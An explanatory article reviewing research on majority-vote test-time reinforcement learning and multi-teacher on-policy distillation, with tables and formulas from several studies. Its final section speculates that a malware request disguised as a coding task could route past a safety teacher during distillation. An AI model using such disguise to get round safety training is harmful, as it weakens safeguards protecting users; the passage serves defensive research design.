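Distillation avoids averaging weights, but a student with several teachers still needs a single target when the teachers disagree. The same problem arises in a simpler form when a model learns from its own samples instead of a teacher. If most samples agree on a wrong answer and a few are right, training on the most common answer favors the wrong answer over the correct ones.

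### How a wrong majority grows

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without an answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model writes, say, 64 solutions to a question, and training treats the most frequent final answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct. Solutions that reach it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the cycle repeats with new samples.

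The method often works well. It raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Majority voting helps here for the same reason it helps with raters, as long as the right answer is the most common one.

Suppose instead that 40% of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and the rest are scattered. The wrong answer wins a vote of 64 samples about 81% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 practically every time. If each round of training doubles the winner's probability relative to every other answer, and the wrong answer wins each round, the shares change as follows:

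| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 4 | 91% | 4% |

After one round, the wrong answer is so far ahead that a vote of 64 will almost never go the other way.

Narrow wins aren't treated any more cautiously than clear ones. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, trace this to the way GRPO scales rewards within a group of responses. If a share $f$ of the samples gave the winning answer, each of them gets a push of

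$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

That push is 2 for each agreeing sample when a fifth of the samples agree, and 0.5 when four fifths do. The total push is the same in both cases, because four times as many samples get the smaller one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also criticises the vote for reducing dozens of samples to one answer and discarding the others, whatever their quality.

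### Agreement without accuracy

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. For a question with two possible answers, let $B$ be 1 if the model's more likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the chance that a vote of $m$ samples happens to favour the less likely answer. Then

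$$P(\text{pseudo-label is wrong}) = B + (1-2B)V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that one sample is right. Taking more samples shrinks $V$ towards zero, which removes the error if the more likely answer is right. If it is wrong, more samples only make a wrong pseudo-label more certain, as with raters who do worse than a coin toss. The size of the majority doesn't show which case applies, just as agreement within a reward ensemble doesn't reveal a shared error.

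In their most extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for school students. The share of samples giving the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. But accuracy had started at only 0.8%, so it could barely fall, and their own improved method collapsed in this case too.

Their results on easier questions are more informative. The table shows accuracy before and after ordinary majority-vote training:

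| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so the smallest model ended up at about the level of guessing. One possible reason is that wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are concentrated on a few letters, while those to an open question are more spread out. The models also went through the multiple-choice questions twice as many times as the open ones.

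But wrong majorities at the start can't explain the whole fall, because Wang and colleagues' own method raised the same small model to 45.3%. Their method updates more cautiously when the vote is divided, and it returns to stored solutions if a settled answer later changes.

### Right answers that disappear

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models and two tests, the models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and kept solving them. Accuracy fell on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

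The damage depended heavily on the model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of the problems, Qwen2.5-7B at 13.8% and Qwen3-4B at 0.8%. Among the problems that Llama got worse at or never learned to solve, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none in the last third of training. So training removed some correct answers that had been the most common, as well as some that few samples gave.

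Lin and colleagues stress that problems with falling accuracy outnumbered newly solved ones by 31 to 1. The comparison is lopsided because it leaves out improvement on problems that the model used to solve sometimes and now always solves. Those gains must have been large, since Llama's average score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% despite the losses. The average alone doesn't show that accuracy fell on more than half the problems.

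### A race decided by early luck

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate which answer a question will settle on. They treat training as a race between the two leading answers. At first, the votes are noisy enough for either to win. But each win raises the winner's share, so its lead soon becomes too large for luck to reverse. If training steps are small, the chance that the initial runner-up takes over is approximately

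$$P\left(Y > \frac{g}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $Y$ is a standard normal variable, $g$ is the initial gap between the two answers' scores, $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. When the fraction is 0.5, the runner-up takes over 31% of the time. Cutting the step size to a quarter doubles the fraction to 1 and lowers the chance to 16%. Smaller steps thus favour the initial leader, whether it is right or wrong.

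This formula assumes that each answer's score moves separately. In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering a third answer's score also lowers the score of whichever leading answer is more closely linked to it. The strengths of these links are given by a table of numbers called the kernel. Hwang and colleagues measured the kernel before training three models on multiple-choice questions, and used it to predict which answer the models would settle on for each question. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The simple formula matched the results only when it assumed steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

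A question counted as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions where training continued, none of the 1,792 settled answers lost its lead. The model answered each question with a single letter, so the law may not hold for long solutions, where many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson and colleagues defend majority rewards in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). In their experiment, majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, compared with 18.9% when the pseudo-label came from one randomly chosen response. Even when the majority is wrong, all the other wrong answers still correctly get no reward, which limits the damage.

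The remaining errors also pushed the model in unrelated directions. The total of such pushes grows only with the square root of the number of questions, so the total for 100 questions is about 10 times that for one. The pushes from correct rewards mostly pointed the same way. By step 20, their total grew with the number of questions raised to the power 0.90, so the total for 100 questions was about 63 times that for one.

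Learning from other questions can therefore correct a model's wrong majority answer. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, it was still wrong on 53 of those but right on 13, about three times as many as chance differences between samples would produce.

This defence has the same limit as the case for averaging raters, because errors cancel only if they are unrelated. If a model misunderstands how a blind person holds a cane, its errors on every question about canes push in the same direction. And although errors may cancel across questions, a wrong pseudo-label rewards the same wrong answer every time its question comes up. That may be why Wilson and colleagues saw repairs in the first 20 steps, while Wang and colleagues saw a collapse when they went through the same 30 competition questions 240 times.

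Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding the majority answer strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates, safe or harmful.

### Abstaining, protecting and checking

Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The 40–30 split in the earlier example would earn no reward. With 32 samples per question, this rule raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary voting. It also prevented a collapse on Minerva, another test of quantitative reasoning, though a smaller model scored slightly worse there with the rule than with ordinary voting.

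Abstaining doesn't help when a large majority is wrong. The method also penalises an answer if fewer than 12.5% of the samples gave it and the model was more uncertain than usual while writing those samples. This removes many mistakes, but it also penalises a right answer that the model reaches rarely and with more uncertainty than usual.

Lin and colleagues' method does more to protect minority answers. While the winning answer is still changing often, the method gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes. Combined with two other safeguards, this cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. But wrong answers with that many votes get the same reward, and a correct answer found in only one sample out of ten gets none.

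Neither method can distinguish a correct minority answer from a wrong one. Liao and colleagues add outside evidence by having a language model turn each solution into a short program and run it. A solution gets extra votes if its answer matches the program's result. Suppose 26 of 64 samples give the same wrong answer and 19 give the right one. If each solution that passes the check counts as five votes, and ten of the 19 pass but none of the 26 do, the right answer wins 59 to 26.

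On AIME 2024, the check raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.8% to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points for the easiest problems and 2 points for the hardest, where the majority answer is wrong more often. The program starts from the model's own solution, so if that solution misreads the question, the program may confirm the mistake. No program can check whether most of a model's samples have overlooked someone's objection to a stereotype.

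### One student, several teachers

In distillation, the student can also learn from a teacher that knows more than it does. Zhang (2026) reviews the current form in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*. The student writes a response, and a teacher reads it and gives feedback on each token, which is a word or part of a word. In a common version, the reward for a token is

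$$\log P_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}) - \log P_{\text{student}}(\text{token})$$

so training makes a token more likely if the teacher would have chosen it more often than the student, and less likely otherwise.

A developer with several specialist teachers can send each prompt to one of them or average their judgments, but averaging can nearly erase what only one teacher knows. Suppose a maths teacher gives the next step of a proof a probability of 90%, while two teachers for other subjects each give it 1%. Sending the prompt to the maths teacher sets the student's target at 90%. Averaging the three probabilities gives 31%, and averaging their logarithms, which suits the formula above, gives only about 4.5% before rescaling.

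Developers mostly choose to send each prompt to one teacher. According to the summary of industry practice in *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash in three stages: it trained specialists from one shared model, sent each of the student's responses to the specialist for its subject, and trained the student on that specialist's feedback. DeepSeek-V4 applied the approach on a larger scale. But Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Branch and Consolidate* that such company reports contain little analysis of why their methods work.

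### One per cent of the tokens

Gao and colleagues ran a controlled test with SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on mathematics, code and following instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from this shared model, one for each subject, and trained a single student with all three as teachers. Every prompt had a subject label, so it always went to the right teacher.

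The last column shows how much of the specialists' gain over the shared model each method recovered:

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 32.4 | 100% |
| Weight averaging | 20.0 | 19.8 | 43.9 | 27.9 | 32.9% |
| Adding task vectors | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 71.7% |
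| Plain distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 35.6% |
| Rebalanced distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 83.4% |

Plain distillation did little better than averaging the specialists' weights, and worse than adding their task vectors. Three separate students, each distilled from one teacher, together recovered 88.0% of the gain, so the teachers didn't cause the poor result.

The main problem was that plain distillation averages the training loss over all tokens, so a long response counts for more than a short one. Responses in mathematics and code averaged about 10,500 tokens, while those for following instructions averaged 409. As a result, instruction-following supplied only 0.99% of the training tokens, though it made up 20.3% of the prompts. Giving it a third of the tokens by adding prompts would have required almost 34 times as many.

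They instead gave each subject a third of the total weight, so each instruction-following token counted about 48 times as much as a token from the other subjects. This raised the instruction score from 43.6 to 47.5 and left the code score almost unchanged, but the mathematics score fell by 0.7 points.

They then let the weights change during training, so that subjects in which the student was still far from its teacher counted for more. This added 0.7 points to the average, while making those subjects count for less caused training to collapse at step 74. Finally, they updated the student's probabilities before every training step, since comparing the teacher with an outdated version of the student gives the wrong correction. This added another 0.8 points.

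Rebalancing accounts for only part of the rise from 35.6% to 83.4%, because the final version also used batches four times as large. With the larger batches, plain distillation scored 29.3, or 54% of the specialists' gain.

### When teachers disagree

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the three teachers gave the student conflicting training signals. They measured the probability each teacher assigned to every token the student wrote. The highest and lowest probabilities differed by a factor of more than 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens, so conflict between the teachers was unlikely to be the main cause of the lost gain.

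Leaving out the most disputed 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens lowered the student's average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and averaging the three teachers wherever they roughly agreed lowered it by 0.83. These losses are small, but they suggest that even mild differences between teachers contained useful information about the subject.

In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) found a better way to use all the teachers. They trained a student with a maths teacher and a code teacher. If both teachers would raise a token's probability, or both would lower it, training does the same. If they disagree, training follows the teacher for that subject, unless the other teacher's probability differs from the student's by a factor of at least 2.2 in the opposite direction. In that case, training makes no update for that token.

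On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the student scored 32.9% with this rule and 27.9% when each prompt went to one teacher. The code teacher scored 36.0%. The student scored 28.2% when training required full agreement, because training skipped every token on which the teachers conflicted, eventually more than 90% of them. A consensus filter on raters' labels also avoids conflict by discarding data.

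The same researchers found that very few tokens matter much. With one maths teacher model, they rewarded only the tokens that the teacher preferred much more strongly than the student did. These were less than 1.5% of the total, yet the student did as well as with ordinary distillation. A rule that drops unusual tokens may therefore drop most of what the student would learn from the teacher.

The teachers in Gao and colleagues' test also had little reason to conflict, because each had changed only modestly from the shared model. Liang and colleagues studied a 35-billion-parameter model and six specialists that had moved further apart:

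| Method | Three similar specialists | Six more distant specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 32.9% | 24.1% |
| Adding task vectors | 71.7% | 37.1% |
| Plain distillation | 35.6% | 30.0% |
| Open-MOPD's rebalanced distillation | 83.4% | 69.2% |
| Liang and colleagues' recipe | Not tested | 97.0% |

The six specialists were on average only 3.6 points better than the shared model, so small differences in score produce large differences in these percentages. There was also a loss not visible in the averages: the student's score on business tasks that involve using tools fell from 72.9 before any distillation to 69.3 after plain distillation.

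Liang and colleagues' recipe begins by averaging the weights of the shared model and all six specialists. The averaged model is a poor final model but a better starting point for training, because its word choices are closer to every teacher's. Training then uses questions that a specialist gets right and the shared model gets wrong, and gives all the teachers equal weight. A frozen copy of the averaged model is a seventh teacher, which helps preserve existing abilities.

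### What might happen with a safety teacher

All this evidence concerns skills. The specialists taught mathematics, code, instruction-following, perception, reasoning and business tasks, and none of the three experiments included a teacher for safety.

Gao and colleagues' results still suggest how safety could get lost, since refusals are usually short. If safety prompts replaced instruction-following in their mixture and refusals averaged 50 tokens, safety would supply about 0.12% of the training tokens. Giving each teacher equal weight would fix this imbalance.

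Sending each prompt to one teacher creates a different risk. If a user disguises a request for malware as an ordinary coding task, the prompt will probably go to the code teacher, which may never have learned to refuse it. The student would then learn nothing from the safety teacher, the only one that would have detected the danger. Under the rule that lets other teachers object, the safety teacher's strong objection could block a training step towards writing the malware. But blocking a step leaves the student unchanged, so a student that already complies wouldn't learn to refuse.

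Adding a safety teacher to Gao and colleagues' open training setup would test this directly. Researchers would need to measure separately how often the student refuses openly harmful requests, harmful requests disguised as code, and harmless requests.
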